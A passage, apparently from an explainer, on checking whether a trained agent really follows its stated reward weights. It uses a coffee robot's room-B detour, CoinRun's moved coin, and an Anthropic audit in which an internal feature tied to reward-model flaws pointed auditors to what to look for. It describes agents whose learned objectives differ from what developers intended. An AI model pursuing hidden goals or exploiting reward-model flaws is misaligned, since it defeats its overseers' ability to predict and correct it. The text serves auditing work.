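Room B is such a test. If the network takes the 12-step detour, its behaviour doesn't match a laptop penalty of 1.5, whatever reward it was trained on. Moving the coin is the equivalent test in CoinRun. The tester has to think of a rival explanation first, and watching the agent succeed at its usual task won't suggest one. Passing a few tests is also weaker evidence for a network than for a planner with fixed reward weights, because a network may behave as if it had different reward weights in different rooms.

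Looking inside the network can suggest rival objectives that nobody would have thought to test. In Anthropic's audit, a team would have known what to look for in the model's answers after finding a feature related to flaws in reward models. Internal evidence is strongest when combined with behavioural evidence, since a feature's label may be wrong and only a change in behaviour can confirm that the feature matters. But usually only the developer has access to the internals, so most users would have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor to examine them.

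The coffee robot's partner could reasonably treat the three weights as a claim about how the designer trained the network, then test the robot in room B and with a colleague beside the detour. If the robot goes around the laptop both times, the partner should plan for that behavior, and the designer should add such rooms to the training. Explaining the weights again more clearly would only make the partner more confident in the wrong prediction.
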